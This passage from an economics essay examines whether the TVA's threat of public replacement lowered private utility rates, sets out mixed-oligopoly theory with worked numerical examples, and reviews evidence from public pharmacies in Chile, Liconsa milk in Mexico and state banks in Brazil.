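| Ohio Edison | +62 | +21 |

The threat of replacement did not ruin the southern companies' business. Alabama Power and Tennessee Electric earned more in 1936 than in 1933 despite their rate cuts, although 1933 was a very bad year for the whole economy. The Edison Electric Institute chose Tennessee Electric as the country's outstanding utility for 1934 because its sales had grown so fast. Lilienthal cited such results to argue that the TVA was doing private companies no harm.

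They also don't show why the companies cut their rates. Once the TVA had demonstrated that lower rates would increase demand, a company might have cut its own rates without fearing the loss of its territory, if the new business was enough to make up for the lost revenue. Either motive would have led to rate cuts in the same years and places.

The threat made it harder for the companies to raise money. In 1936 Tennessee Electric's 6 percent preferred shares sold for between $56 and $72, and Ohio Edison's $6 preferred shares for more than $100. Jenness cites an estimate that ten utilities within the TVA's reach would have saved $4.9 million by refinancing their old bonds and preferred shares at current rates, but investors' fear of the TVA made this impossible. Willkie said that his southern companies had budgeted $16 million for construction in 1937 but needed about $33 million. He had good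 reason to exaggerate, but the share prices support his claim. Customers who gained lower rates could later get worse service because of this kind of underinvestment.

### Public and private prices across the country

Private utilities outside the Tennessee Valley also faced the threat of replacement, since towns in many states could vote to set up their own utilities, so economists have looked for its effect in national data. Emmons (1997), in *Implications Of Ownership, Regulation, And Market Structure For Performance*, studied utilities serving cities of at least 50,000 people in 1930 and 1942, before and after the main New Deal reforms. Cities then differed widely in who owned the utility, how the state regulated it and whether it had competitors, so he could treat those differences as a natural experiment.

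Emmons estimated supply and demand together, because prices and electricity use affect each other. Someone who only compared prices and ownership might mistake a city with heavy demand for one with a well-run utility. He found that regulation, public ownership and competition all reduced prices and brought them closer to the efficient level. This agrees with his 1993 study, in which he concluded that Roosevelt's use of competition had produced better results than the traditional regulation of utilities as natural monopolies.

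Those findings support the New Deal's general approach, but they do not isolate the effect of the threat of replacement. A city with a public utility may have low prices because that utility charges less, which is little evidence of how a private company in the next city behaves. Large cities are also a special case because they had more customers per mile of wire and could more easily afford their own systems.

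*Ownership and the price of residential electricity* (Kitchens and Jaworski, 2017) compares what public and private utilities charged for typical monthly amounts of power in 1935 and 1940. It uses prices from more than 15,000 markets, covering nearly all the electricity generated for American homes. The difference was small in 1935 and negligible in 1940. Earlier research, which used a sample of large urban markets, had found that public utilities charged less.

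They think a "market for ownership" helped discourage both kinds of utility from overcharging. A private company that overcharged risked a campaign for municipal ownership. A public utility that overcharged risked trouble at the next election, and the growth of private provision limited it too. On this view, public and private prices were similar because customers could replace either kind of owner, which is how Roosevelt expected the birch rod to work.

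However, prices could also be equal if the threat had no effect. Suppose public utilities charge 4 cents per kWh and private ones would charge 5 if left alone, but fear of a takeover brings the private price down to 4. The price gap is then zero, but it would also be zero if both kinds of utility always had costs of 4 cents and commissions held prices to that level, or if both were wasteful and charged 5. The gap alone therefore cannot show whether the threat worked, was unnecessary, or failed.

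The change between 1935 and 1940 is also of little help in measuring the threat's effect, because much of that effect may have come earlier. By 1935 the TVA had been selling power for more than a year, the PWA was financing town systems, and private companies had begun to cut their rates. Equal prices do not imply equal costs, because public utilities paid less tax and could borrow more cheaply. If they charged the same as private companies despite these advantages, the private companies may have been more efficient or may have accepted lower profits.

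### Cheap power in the Southeast

Private companies' prices also differed greatly between regions, and supporters of public power took this as evidence that federal competition worked. The Rural Electrification Administration (REA), which lent money to farmers' cooperatives, recorded what the cooperatives paid private companies for wholesale power in the year to June 1949:

| States | Federal or state power supplier in the region | Price (cents per kWh) |
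|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Georgia, Alabama, Mississippi | TVA and a South Carolina state authority | 0.64 to 0.76 |
| Maine, New Hampshire, Vermont, New York, Pennsylvania | None comparable | 1.12 to 1.44 |
| Louisiana, Arkansas, Oklahoma, Texas, New Mexico | Southwestern Power Administration | 0.63 to 0.74 |
| Missouri, Kansas, Illinois, Iowa, Wisconsin, Minnesota | None comparable | 0.93 to 1.44 |

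These figures are a better test of the threat than household prices in one respect. All the sellers were private and all the buyers were cooperatives, so public utilities' taxes and loans do not distort the comparison. The cooperatives could also threaten to switch more easily than households could, because federal suppliers had to give them preference. Where a federal agency was actively selling power, private companies charged the cooperatives little more than half as much as they did elsewhere.

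Fuel could explain much of the difference. Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana had cheap natural gas, and their companies would probably have charged less than New England's with or without a federal competitor. Prices also varied within the regions that had no large federal supplier. The lowest price in the Northeast was in Pennsylvania, which mined its own coal, and the lowest in the north-central group was in Kansas, which had gas. The number of customers per mile and each cooperative's power use would also have affected the cost of serving it. The figures are for a single year, so they cannot show whether the Southeast was already cheaper before 1933.

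Distance from the TVA might be a better guide than region. In a pamphlet that FEE quotes critically, the TVA said that private companies' household rates tended to be lower the closer the companies were to the valley, and that cooperatives' wholesale rates followed the same pattern. *The Role of Publicly Provided Electricity in Economic Development* (Kitchens 2014) quotes a 1965 report in which the TVA later compared its influence to a pebble dropped in a pond. We would expect this pattern if companies cut their rates because they feared the TVA, but also if the companies near the valley simply had good rivers and nearby coal.

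Kitchens's study followed counties over time and found that the TVA had little effect on economic growth in the South. He attributes this to the TVA's institutional history and the contracts it signed to expand its territory. Pressure on neighbouring companies could also have contributed. If they matched the TVA's rates, counties outside its territory would have gained cheap power too, and comparing the two groups of counties would understate the TVA's effect.

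### A comparison that would settle the matter

A proper test would follow private companies that the TVA could plausibly replace and similar companies that it could not, from before 1933 until at least 1940. People at the time took the distance over which the TVA could transmit power to be 200 to 300 miles, which gives a rough boundary. The effect of the threat would be

effect = change in the nearby companies' bills − change in the distant companies' bills

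Suppose households using 100 kWh a month paid $5.50 in 1932 both near the valley and far from it, and that by 1940 they paid $3.50 near it and $4.25 far away. The nearby bill fell by $2.00 and the distant one by $1.25, so the estimated effect of the TVA is a cut of 75 cents. Using a fixed 100 kWh avoids the problem with average prices, and subtracting the distant companies' change removes the national decline. Comparing each area's bill with its own earlier bill also removes the effect of permanent differences in fuel or terrain. The estimate still assumes that bills in the two areas would have changed by the same amount without the TVA.

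Neither Emmons nor Kitchens and Jaworski report this comparison among their main findings, and the TVA's distance figures don't cover the years before it existed, so the evidence that the threat lowered private rates is only suggestive. Rates fell where one would expect, at about the right time, and in Alabama perhaps by much more than the national average. Some effect is therefore likely, but the price gap and the regional figures don't establish its size.

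Even this test would not separate the threat of replacement from comparison, because a company near the valley was exposed to both. Rates from before and after 1959 could separate the two. That year Congress barred the TVA from expanding, so its neighbours no longer had to fear that it would take their towns, though anyone could still compare their rates with the TVA's. If private rates near the boundary then rose relative to rates elsewhere, the threat had been keeping them down. GAO, the federal government's audit office, found in the 1970s that the TVA still charged less than most of its neighbours, but a finding from one decade does not show whether the gap widened after 1959.

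### The end of the threat

The purchase of Tennessee Electric ended the contest in most of Tennessee, and the TVA then secured its position by contract. By 1940 it had signed 110 nearly identical power contracts, mostly with towns and cooperatives. Each ran for twenty years and required the buyer to buy all its electricity from the TVA. Neither side could end the contract early. Neuburger points out that the TVA had good reason to want such terms in the 1930s, because it was building dams ahead of demand and the larger towns might have gone back to a private supplier.

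From 1949 Congress paid for nine coal-fired plants, and neighbouring utilities feared that the TVA would use the extra power to enter their territories. President Eisenhower objected that taxpayers across the country were paying for cheap electricity in one region. Under a compromise law in 1959, Congress stopped funding the power program and let the TVA borrow up to $750 million by selling bonds, which it could repay only from power sales. In exchange, the law barred the TVA from selling power outside a boundary known as the fence.

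The fence protected the private companies from the TVA, but it also made the TVA more dependent on its existing customers. If a large city left, the TVA could not replace it with one outside the fence, and it would still have to repay its bonds. The TVA's contracts with towns from the late 1950s allowed either side to end the agreement after ten years, with four years' notice.

In 2019 the TVA asked its 153 local utilities to sign much stricter contracts. These run for twenty years and are extended by a year every year, so a utility that wants to leave must give twenty years' notice. It loses a discount and other protections as soon as it gives notice. In 2021 four utilities asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to let them buy power elsewhere and bring it in over the TVA's lines, but the commission refused. One was in Athens, Tennessee, which had signed its first twenty-year contract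 with the TVA in May 1939.

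## Competing on price and output: the theory of mixed oligopoly

The TVA and its private neighbours competed for whole towns. In banking, air travel and many other industries, public and private firms sell to the same customers at the same time. A public firm in such a market can push the price down by selling more, though its rivals may cut their output in response.

### The standard model

The idea entered economic theory with Merrill and Schneider's *Government Firms in Oligopoly Industries* (1966). They treated competition between public and private firms as a fourth way to control an industry, besides public ownership, private ownership, and private ownership restrained by regulation and antitrust law. As Capuano and De Feo describe the model in *Mixed duopoly, privatization and the shadow cost of public funds* (2006), the private firms colluded, and all firms had the same constant cost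 per unit up to their capacity. A public firm could then lower the price and raise total output while every firm still made a profit.

Few economists followed this up at first. The model that most later work builds on came from De Fraja and Delbono (1989), in *Alternative Strategies of a Public Enterprise in Oligopoly*. One public firm and n private firms sell the same product. They all decide at the same time how much to produce, and the price falls until buyers take everything:

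p = a − Q

Here p is the price, Q is total output, and a is the price at which nobody would buy. A firm that produces q units has costs of

f + kq²/2

where f is a fixed cost and k measures how quickly costs rise with output. The firm's marginal cost, the cost of its last unit, is kq. It goes up as the firm produces more, as it does for a power company that runs its cheapest plants first. The public firm has the same costs as the private ones, so nothing in the result depends on public firms being badly run.

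The public firm maximises social welfare, so it adds units until the last one costs as much as buyers will pay for it. Its output q₀ satisfies p = kq₀. A private firm stops sooner. When it sells one more unit, it receives the price p but also lowers the price of the q units it was already selling, so its revenue rises by only p − q. It stops when p − q = kq, or p = (1 + k)q.

These two conditions give q₀ = q(1 + k)/k, so the public firm always produces more than a private one. Substituting this into the demand equation gives

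a − q(1 + k)/k − nq = (1 + k)q

and solving for each firm's output gives

public firm: q₀ = a(1 + k) / ((1 + k)² + nk)

each private firm: q = ak / ((1 + k)² + nk)

If the public firm behaved like a private one, all n + 1 firms would produce a/(n + 2 + k).

### A public firm against one, two and three rivals

Suppose a is $100, k is 1 and there are no fixed costs. Against one private rival, the public firm makes 40 units and the rival makes 20, so the price is $40. Two private firms would make 25 each, and the price would be $50. The public firm therefore makes 15 more units than a private firm would, and its rival makes 5 fewer. Unlike the village baker's offsetting response, this one cancels only a third of the public firm's increase.

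Buyers value the 60 units at $4,200, the area under the demand curve. The public firm spends $800 on production and the private firm spends $200, which leaves welfare of $3,200. With two private firms, buyers value 50 units at $3,750 and production costs $625, so welfare is $3,125, which is $75 lower than with the public firm.

The benefit shrinks as the number of private rivals grows, and with three it becomes a small loss:

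| Private rivals | Price with public firm | Price if all are private | Welfare with public firm | Welfare if all are private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40.0 | $50.0 | $3,200 | $3,125 |
| 2 | $33.3 | $40.0 | $3,611 | $3,600 |
| 3 | $28.6 | $33.3 | $3,878 | $3,889 |

Welfare can fall even though the price is lower with a public firm in every row, because the firms divide production inefficiently. Against one rival, the public firm's last unit costs it $40, while the private firm could have made another for about $20. Moving some production from the public firm to the private one would save money, but the private firm doesn't want to sell more because that would lower its price.

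De Donder (2005), in *L'entreprise publique en concurrence*, a French survey of the field, describes this as a trade-off between getting the total output right and producing it cheaply. In the example, the gain is how much welfare would rise if all the firms shared the larger output equally, and the loss is the extra cost of dividing it unequally.

| Private rivals | Gain from higher output | Loss from uneven production | Net effect |
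|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $175.0 | $100.0 | +$75.0 |
| 2 | $103.7 | $92.6 | +$11.1 |
| 3 | $65.2 | $76.5 | −$11.3 |

The gain falls quickly because private firms compete harder as their number grows, which leaves less for a public firm to correct. The loss falls more slowly because, in this example, the public firm produces twice as much as each rival, however many rivals there are.

De Fraja and Delbono proved that once there are enough private firms, a public firm that cares about welfare should act as if it cared only about profit. They called this "rather paradoxical" in an earlier version of their work, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Welfare Maximizing Oligopolist* (1986). The number of rivals required depends on costs. If the cost parameter k is 2 instead of 1, the public firm still helps slightly against three rivals and does harm only against four.

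I would not give much weight to the $11 harm, which is about 0.3 percent of welfare in the market with three rivals. The harm also depends on counting a dollar of profit as equal to a dollar saved by customers. In that market, the public firm saves customers $329, reduces the private firms' profits by $332 and earns $9 less itself. A government that wanted a yardstick mainly to help customers would keep the public firm however many rivals it had.

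In the model, this kind of discipline is limited. A lower market price benefits all buyers, including the private firm's customers, but the private firm doesn't start to behave like the public one. Against a single public rival, it still holds back output and charges $40 for a unit that costs it $20 to make, though in a smaller market.

### Who moves first

So far the firms have chosen their output at the same time. If one commits itself first, the other has to respond to what it has done. Economists call the first mover a Stackelberg leader. Here are the possibilities with one public and one private firm, using the same demand and costs:

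| Arrangement | Public output | Private output | Price | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at once | 40.0 | 20.0 | $40.0 | $3,200 |
| Public firm first | 35.7 | 21.4 | $42.9 | $3,214 |
| Private firm first | 37.5 | 25.0 | $37.5 | $3,281 |
| Public firm announces a rule | 33.3 | 33.3 | $33.3 | $3,333 |

A public firm that moves first limits its output slightly so that its rivals will produce more. Welfare is never lower than under privatisation, because the public firm could always choose a private firm's output, and its rivals would then respond as they would in a fully private market. Against three rivals, a public leader raises welfare to $3,906, compared with $3,889 in the private market. De Fraja and Delbono's paradox therefore disappears if the public firm can commit to its output first.

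More surprisingly, welfare can rise further when the private firm leads. If the private firm makes one unit less, the public firm responds by making half a unit more. Holding back therefore raises the price only half as much as it would if the public firm's output were fixed, so the private firm has less reason to do it. De Donder notes that the ranking of public and private leadership depends on the firms' costs, so the order in the table doesn't always hold.

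*Government Enterprise* (Harris and Wiens, 1980) proposed the rule that produces the best outcome in the table. The public firm calculates the ideal total output, here 66.7 units, and announces that it will make up any difference between that total and what private firms produce. A private firm can then no longer raise the price by producing less, because the public firm would produce the missing units. It therefore takes the price of $33.3 as given and produces until its own marginal cost reaches that price. Under this rule the private firm does behave as the public firm does, and the result is as good as if the government owned both firms and ran them perfectly.

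The public firm would need to know a lot about demand and costs to calculate the right total output, but Harris and Wiens showed that it could find it by trial and error. Suppose it starts with a target of 60 units in total, which means a price of $40. The private firm makes 40 units and the public firm makes the other 20, at a marginal cost of $20. Because this is below the price, the public firm raises the target until its marginal cost equals the price, which happens at a total of 66.7 units. It never has to ask the private firm about its costs. Harris and Wiens also saw an advantage over a regulator, because a public firm knows its own production costs and can learn something from them about the costs of similar firms. This is close to the original idea of a yardstick.

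Private firms that understand the search can undermine it. By producing less than they otherwise would, they make the public firm produce more. This raises its marginal cost, so it lowers the target and the price rises. The announcement must also be credible. If the private firm stopped producing altogether, the public firm would have to make all 66.7 units, and the last one would cost $66.7 to make and sell for half that. De Donder adds that the theory assumes the public firm can commit itself and the private firm cannot. A government that must fund spare capacity every year may not be able to make such a commitment.

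### A less efficient public firm

The paradox also depends on rising marginal costs. If every firm can produce any amount at the same constant cost per unit, the public firm expands until the price equals that cost. Private firms then can't make a profit, so they produce nothing. Customers get the ideal outcome, but the market is no longer mixed. To keep private firms in the market, economists usually assume either that marginal costs rise with output or that the public firm is less efficient. *A Mixed Oligopoly Where Private Firms Survive Welfare Maximisation* argues that both assumptions are questionable and that they explain why the usual models find only modest benefits from public firms.

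Suppose demand is the same as in the earlier example, but the public firm spends $10 a unit while the private firm produces at no cost. If they choose output at the same time, the public firm makes 80 units, the private firm makes 10, and the price is $10. Customers do very well, but the higher-cost firm makes nearly all the output. Welfare is $4,150.

Suppose the government now sells the public firm. If its costs stay at $10, the price rises to $36.7 and welfare falls to $4,061. If the new owners eliminate the extra cost, welfare rises to $4,444, even though the two private firms charge more than the public firm did. In this example, a sale that eliminates the extra cost raises welfare only if that cost was more than about $6 a unit. The case for selling therefore depends heavily on whether public firms really have higher costs. Poyago-Theotoky, in the 2024 survey *Mixed Oligopoly and Public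 Enterprises*, finds that the many studies of this question give mixed results.

The order of moves matters even more here. If the private firm chooses first, it knows that the public firm will enter whenever the price is above $10, so it produces 90 units and sells them at $10. Welfare is $4,950. This is a simple form of Roosevelt's birch rod, since the public firm keeps the price down while producing nothing. It must still be ready to produce, and the example leaves out that cost.

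Some economists let the firms choose the order of moves by adding an earlier stage in which each firm announces whether it will move early or late. Two private firms competing on output both choose to move early, because neither wants to follow. A public firm may prefer to follow, since it benefits when a lower-cost rival produces more. Lu (2005), in *Endogenous Timing in a Mixed Oligopoly with Foreign Competitors*, found that a less efficient public firm always follows its domestic private rivals when foreign firms also compete in the market.

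Capuano and De Feo (2009), in *On Public Inefficiencies in a Mixed Duopoly*, used this approach to reconsider privatisation. They assumed constant marginal costs, a less efficient public firm, and taxes that cost society more than the money they raise. Because the public firm's profits reduce the need for these taxes, it has a reason to care about profit. They found that telling a public firm to maximise profit never raises welfare unless it also becomes more efficient. Two profit-seeking firms always choose at the same time, whereas a firm that cares about welfare can bring about a better outcome in which one firm chooses before the other. De Fraja and Delbono's warning about too many private rivals therefore does not apply to every industry.

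### A duty to break even

In the first example, the public firm made a profit of $800 because it sold every unit at the cost of the last one, and most units cost less than that to produce. But a firm with a large fixed cost and a constant marginal cost would lose money if it charged only its marginal cost. Governments often forbid such losses, as Congress did when it required the TVA to repay its bonds from power sales.

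Suppose two firms each have a fixed cost of $500 and a marginal cost of $10, with the same demand as before. If both are private, the price is $40 and each earns $400 after paying its fixed cost. If one is public and produces as much as it can without making a loss, the price falls to about $16.50. The public firm sells 77 units and the private firm about 6.5, so the private firm earns only $42 towards its fixed cost. The private firm might keep operating for a while if it has already paid for its plant, but it will not replace the plant when it wears out. The public firm can then supply the whole market at about $16.

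Cremer, Marchand and Thisse studied this case in 1989, assuming that public firms pay their workers a wage premium. According to De Donder, they found that the best number of public firms depends on fixed costs and the premium. If both are low enough, one public firm is best, because a second would force the first to produce less to break even. With low fixed costs and a high premium, a single public firm reduces output, but making the whole industry public raises welfare.

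They also found that nationalising an existing firm is always better than creating a new one, because a new firm adds another fixed cost to the industry. This counts against founding a public firm where entry is very expensive. But they assume the two firms would be equally good under government ownership, and they leave out the political difficulty of taking over a private company.

### When firms compete on price

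Electricity companies and airlines compete by setting prices. If such firms sold identical products and could supply any amount, the one with the lowest price would take the whole market. Two private firms with the same constant costs would undercut each other until neither made a profit, and a public firm would have nothing to correct. In practice, firms usually have to build capacity before they can compete on price. *The Kreps-Scheinkman Game in Mixed Duopolies* (Tasnádi and Bakó, 2017) shows that this leads to the same results as a model in which firms choose only output, with or without a public firm. The output model therefore suits industries in which firms build plants before they know what they can charge.

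Price competition also leads to different results when products differ, because a firm can then charge more than its rival without losing all its customers. Suppose each firm's sales are

100 − 2 × (its own price) + (its rival's price)

and production costs nothing. Two private firms would each charge $33.3. If one is public and wants to maximise welfare, it charges $14.3 and the private firm charges $28.6. The private firm has made a matching response, but a weak one, cutting its price by only a quarter as much as the public firm has.

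The public firm charges a price above zero, although its product costs nothing to make. A price of zero would attract some customers who value the private firm's product more but are put off by its higher price. Their switching would reduce welfare, which the public firm seeks to increase.

Private firms can therefore follow a public firm's price cuts even in a market where they would respond to its higher output by producing less. Yet in a 2010 study by Ghosh and Mitra, reported by Poyago-Theotoky, customers in markets with a public firm did better when firms competed on output than on price. Competing on output made the public firm more aggressive. Total welfare was higher under price competition because profits were larger. Without a public firm, customers do better under price competition. Economists have also applied the mixed-oligopoly framework to quality, pollution and research races,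 where rivals can respond differently.

### When new firms can enter

In all these examples, the number of private firms is fixed. If new firms can enter freely, they will keep entering until the next one could not make a profit, and a public firm may then have no effect on the price.

If every firm in the standard model with a = 100 and k = 1 also has a fixed cost of $150, a private firm breaks even when it makes 10 units and the price is $20. Eight private firms therefore share the market and supply 80 units. If the government adds a public firm that maximises welfare, that firm makes 20 units, the output at which its marginal cost equals the $20 price. Two private firms leave and the other six still make 10 units each, so total output stays at 80 units and the price at $20.

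Customers gain nothing in this case, and the remaining private firms still make no profit, so the only change in welfare is the public firm's profit of $50. This explains why Matsumura and Kanda, in *Mixed Oligopoly at Free Entry Markets* (2005), found that a market with a public firm is better than one without it if and only if the public firm doesn't lose money. They also found that the public firm should always aim to maximize welfare when entry is free, unlike in De Fraja and Delbono's model.

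If the public firm instead produces as much as it can without making a loss, it makes 30 units and three private firms leave. The price, the industry's total costs and welfare are then the same as without the public firm. *Mixed oligopoly, public firm behavior, and free private entry* (2012) found that this holds whenever a break-even public firm and private firms can survive together. The public firm's output is three times that of any rival, which may look like success, but it only replaces the output of the three firms that left.

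Free entry can also reverse the earlier results on timing. *What role should public enterprises play in free-entry markets?* found that welfare is highest when the private firms move first and lowest when the public firm does. In *Multiple Long-Run Equilibria in a Free-Entry Mixed Oligopoly* (Haraguchi and Matsumura, 2018), private firms enter before the government decides whether to privatise its firm. Either full public ownership or full privatisation can then persist, and full privatisation is the worst policy for welfare.

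A public firm that competes on output can therefore keep prices down in the long run only if something stops new private firms from entering, such as the cost of a plant or a shortage of suitable sites. Without such a barrier, private firms will leave or stay out until the price returns to its earlier level.

### Output subsidies

A government might get the same benefits without owning a firm, by paying private firms to produce more. In the original two-firm example, the ideal is for each firm to make 33.3 units. Private firms make only 25 each, but a subsidy of $33.3 a unit would persuade them to make the ideal amount.

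Suppose the government pays the same subsidy when one of the firms is public. Each firm still makes 33.3 units, because the public firm ignores a subsidy that only moves money from taxpayers to a firm. Output, price and welfare are the same whether that firm is public or private. White discovered this in 1996, and Poyago-Theotoky calls it the privatisation neutrality theorem. It applies to any number of private firms, so the paradox of the public firm that does harm also disappears when the subsidy is paid.

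The subsidy in this example would cost taxpayers about $2,220 and raise welfare by $208 compared with an unsubsidised private market. In the theorem, the payment is a transfer that costs society nothing, but Capuano and De Feo assume, more realistically, that raising taxes has a cost of its own. If raising each dollar costs society an extra 10 cents, the subsidy does slightly more harm than good. Poyago-Theotoky adds that international organisations such as the World Trade Organization generally disapprove of output subsidies.

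The theorem also fails when a public firm moves first and keeps that position after its sale. Privatisation then lowers welfare under a uniform subsidy, although *Stackelberg mixed oligopoly with asymmetric subsidies* shows that the government can restore the ideal outcome by paying firms different subsidies. The theorem also fails when the public firm has higher costs. Tomaru and Wang (2018), in *Optimal Privatization and Subsidization Policies in a Mixed Duopoly*, found that a subsidy could divide output efficiently before privatisation, but that the firm would produce too much once privatised.

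### Part-private ownership

A government can also keep its firm but make it care less about welfare and more about profit. Matsumura (1998), in *Partial privatization in mixed duopoly*, studied a firm with both public and private shareholders that maximises

θ × (social welfare) + (1 − θ) × (its own profit)

where θ is 1 for a fully public firm, 0 for a fully private one, and increases with the government's share. Matsumura found that neither extreme is best when the firm has one private rival.

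The original example shows why. When the public firm makes 40 units, its last unit costs $40 to make and is worth $40 to the buyer, so society loses almost nothing if the firm makes slightly less. The rival responds by making more, and each extra unit costs it only about $20. If the public firm cuts output from 40 units to 37, the rival raises its own from 20 to 21, and welfare rises by $13.

The best value of θ in this example is 0.8. The firm then makes 35.7 units, the same as if it were fully public and moved first. Giving profit a little weight therefore substitutes for the ability to commit to an output in advance. With three private rivals, the best θ falls to about 0.57. This fits Lin and Matsumura's result, reported by Poyago-Theotoky, that the best degree of privatisation increases with the number of private firms.

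A public firm that moves first has less to gain from private shareholders, because it already takes its rivals' response into account. *Partial Privatization in Mixed Duopoly* found that selling part of such a firm helps only if the government cares more about consumers than about profits. De Donder points out that full privatisation can be best if the public and private firms have different costs, which is an exception to Matsumura's claim that it never is.

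It is hard to know how a government would set θ in practice. A 60 percent shareholding does not automatically make managers give welfare a weight of 60 percent, and a majority owner could tell them to ignore the other shareholders. De Donder therefore treats the choice of shareholding as part of a wider question about what goals to give a public firm. He describes a 2002 study in which White showed that several sets of instructions can produce the same market outcome. A government that cares most about profits might even tell its firm to favour consumers, so outsiders cannot work out the government's real aims from the firm's official goals.

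Most of these models also assume that the public firm's managers do as they are told. In practice, a manager who cares about the firm's size may use its freedom from the profit motive to expand it. *Incentives for Anticompetitive Behavior by Public Enterprises* argues that such a firm can have a stronger incentive than a private one to sell below cost, raise its rivals' costs or keep new competitors out. A public firm's low price may therefore mean that it is serving its customers well, or that it is willing to lose money to drive out a more efficient rival.

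## How private firms have responded to public competitors in other markets

In mixed-oligopoly theory, private firms may either match a public rival or offset it. Economists have studied how private sellers actually responded in Chilean medicines, Mexican milk, Brazilian bank loans, Pakistani village schools and American nursing homes. Unlike the evidence on the TVA, most of these studies record what private sellers did before and after a public competitor arrived or improved, and compare this with other places or sellers.

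### Cheap medicine and cheap milk

Three pharmacy chains had about 80 percent of Chile's market, and an antitrust case found them guilty of collusion after a scandal in 2008. In October 2015 the mayor of a large county responded to public anger by opening a municipal pharmacy. Other mayors followed, and 146 of the country's 344 counties had public pharmacies by the end of 2018. Their prices averaged about a third of those at private pharmacies. Most public pharmacies bought through a state body that also negotiated for public hospitals, and they added little or no markup.

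*The Economics of the Public Option* (Atal, Cuesta and colleagues, 2024) measures how public pharmacies affected private ones. It uses monthly prices and sales for 66 local markets from 2014 to 2018 to compare markets where a public pharmacy had opened with markets that did not have one yet or never got one. Eighteen months after an opening, private pharmacies in the area were selling about 4 percent less and had raised their prices by 1 percent.

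Raising prices makes sense for a private firm if the customers it lost were the ones who cared most about price. Suppose a private pharmacy pays $4 for a medicine, and sixty of its customers will pay up to $10 and the other forty up to $8. At $8 it sells to all of them and makes a profit of $400, while at $10 it would sell to sixty and make $360, so it charges $8. Then a public pharmacy opens and twenty of the forty switch to it. The private pharmacy would now make only $320 at $8 but still $360 at $10, so it raises its price.

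If every customer, including the sixty, would switch to the public pharmacy unless the private pharmacy cut its price to $7, the private pharmacy would do so instead and make $300. Whether a private firm raises or lowers its price therefore depends on how many customers it might lose and on which ones.

Chile's public pharmacies mainly suited people who would put up with inconvenience to save money. Each county had only one, and the average resident had 20 private pharmacies closer to home. The public pharmacies also had shorter hours and longer waits, and stocked about two versions of a typical drug, compared with fifteen at private ones. Atal and colleagues conclude that the more price-sensitive customers went to the public pharmacy while the others used private ones.

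The sorting is an inference, because the price and sales records do not show who left. It fits another finding, that private sales fell by 4.5 percent for drugs that treat chronic conditions and by 2.8 percent for other drugs. People who buy the same medicine every month have more to gain from a long trip. But private prices rose by about 1 percent for both kinds of drug, so the drugs that lost more sales did not have larger price increases.

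The mayors also chose when to open their pharmacies, and many did so shortly before the 2016 local elections. The results would be biased if mayors had opened pharmacies where private prices were already rising. Atal and colleagues found no sign of that in the year before an opening, and delays in getting sanitary permits made some of the timing accidental.

The 1 percent increase in private prices mattered because most people still bought from private pharmacies. A public pharmacy in every county would save Chileans about $61.5 million a year, or 1.6 percent of their spending on drugs, which is slightly more than the pharmacies would cost. An estimate that ignored the private price increases would be about $101 million, which is 64 percent too high.

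In Mexico a similar competitor had the opposite effect. The government company Liconsa sells fortified milk in its own stores for about a third of the average private price. Buyers need a ration card and have to queue at set times, which can be as early as 6:30 in the morning. A blind tasting confirmed that the milk also tastes worse than private brands. The private market is concentrated, with LALA and Alpura accounting for 58 percent of all milk sales.

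Jiménez-Hernández and Seira (2022), in *Should the Government Sell You Goods?*, studied a campaign against hunger in 2013 and 2014 that opened hundreds of new Liconsa stores. They divided the country into hexagons with five-mile sides and used the shopping records of thousands of urban households to track milk purchases in each hexagon before and after a store opened there. After two years, the average price of private milk had fallen by 2.3 percent. They found no evidence that private suppliers left or offered fewer products.

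The government put its new stores in poorer areas with many eligible households, so a local slump could have lowered prices at the same time. If so, other groceries should have become cheaper too, but the prices of soft drinks, yogurt and cereal did not change when a store opened. The study measured the average price households paid per litre, so part of the fall could still have come from households switching to cheaper private brands.

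Scale probably explains part of the difference between the two countries. Public pharmacies had reached a market share of about 4 percent by the end of 2018. Liconsa had 13 percent of urban milk sales by value and, because its price was low, about 30 percent of the litres sold. A year after a new store opened, the share of households buying government milk had risen by 10 percentage points, while the share buying any private milk had fallen by only 3. Many of Liconsa's new customers therefore still bought some private milk, which gave private companies a reason to keep competing for them. That reason may have been weak, since households that bought government milk got about 85 percent of their milk from Liconsa.

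The two cases differ most in their effect on people who never use the public seller. Chileans who stayed with private pharmacies paid more because the public ones existed. In Mexico, the public milk stores made private milk cheaper, even for households that never used the stores. Jiménez-Hernández and Seira used a market model to compare the stores with a cash transfer of equal cost. In the model, richer households did slightly worse with the stores than with the transfer, but their loss would have been nearly four times as large if private prices had not fallen.

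Private sellers in both countries continued to charge far more than the public price. The model predicts that private milk would become only 2.4 percent more expensive if the Mexican government closed all its milk stores and gave the money to households.

### Why cheap loans were not enough in Brazil

Brazil's two large state-owned commercial banks, Banco do Brasil and Caixa Econômica Federal, charged businesses much lower interest rates than private banks long before anyone tried to use them to push private rates down. Before 2012, the average gap on working-capital loans, which firms use to cover day-to-day costs, was almost 13 percentage points. The lower public rates alone had not brought private rates down to match. The public banks made only a small share of these loans, so most firms had to pay the private rate.

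In March 2012 the government announced that both banks would lend much more at low rates, to force private banks to lower theirs. The public banks' new working-capital loans rose from about R$520 million a month to R$2.8 billion. Joaquim, Netto and Ornelas studied the results in *Government Banks and Interventions in Credit Markets* (2025), using the central bank's register of nearly all business loans in the country.

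Before the policy, private banks charged 7.6 percentage points more than public banks for loans made in the same month to firms of the same size and industry in the same town. Afterwards the gap narrowed by about 6 points, or by 3.3 when comparing only loans from the same bank to the same firm. Micro firms benefited most. The reduction was about two thirds as large for small firms and about one third as large for medium and large firms.

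This method uses the public banks' rates to estimate what private rates would have been without the policy. This is a weakness because the policy was aimed at the public banks and may have changed their rates too. *Effects of State-Owned Banks’ Programs to Stimulate Credit*, a paper from Brazil's central bank, describes cuts in the public banks' lending rates as part of the programmes, but Joaquim and colleagues found that these rates hardly changed on the loans they studied. If the public banks' rates did fall, the narrowing of the gap between private and public rates would understate how much private banks cut theirs.

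Monetary policy could have had the opposite effect on the estimate. The interest rate at which banks lend to each other fell from about 12.5 percent in July 2011 to 7.5 percent in October 2012. Private banks charged more for loans to begin with, so their rates may have had further to fall. The gap was also narrowing before March 2012, although the drop that followed was too sharp to be just a continuation of that trend.

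A second comparison avoids most of these problems. Public banks expanded more in towns where they had held a larger share of business lending two years before the policy. Joaquim and colleagues found that private banks' lending rates also fell further in those towns. A nationwide fall in interest rates would not produce that pattern unless it affected those towns differently.

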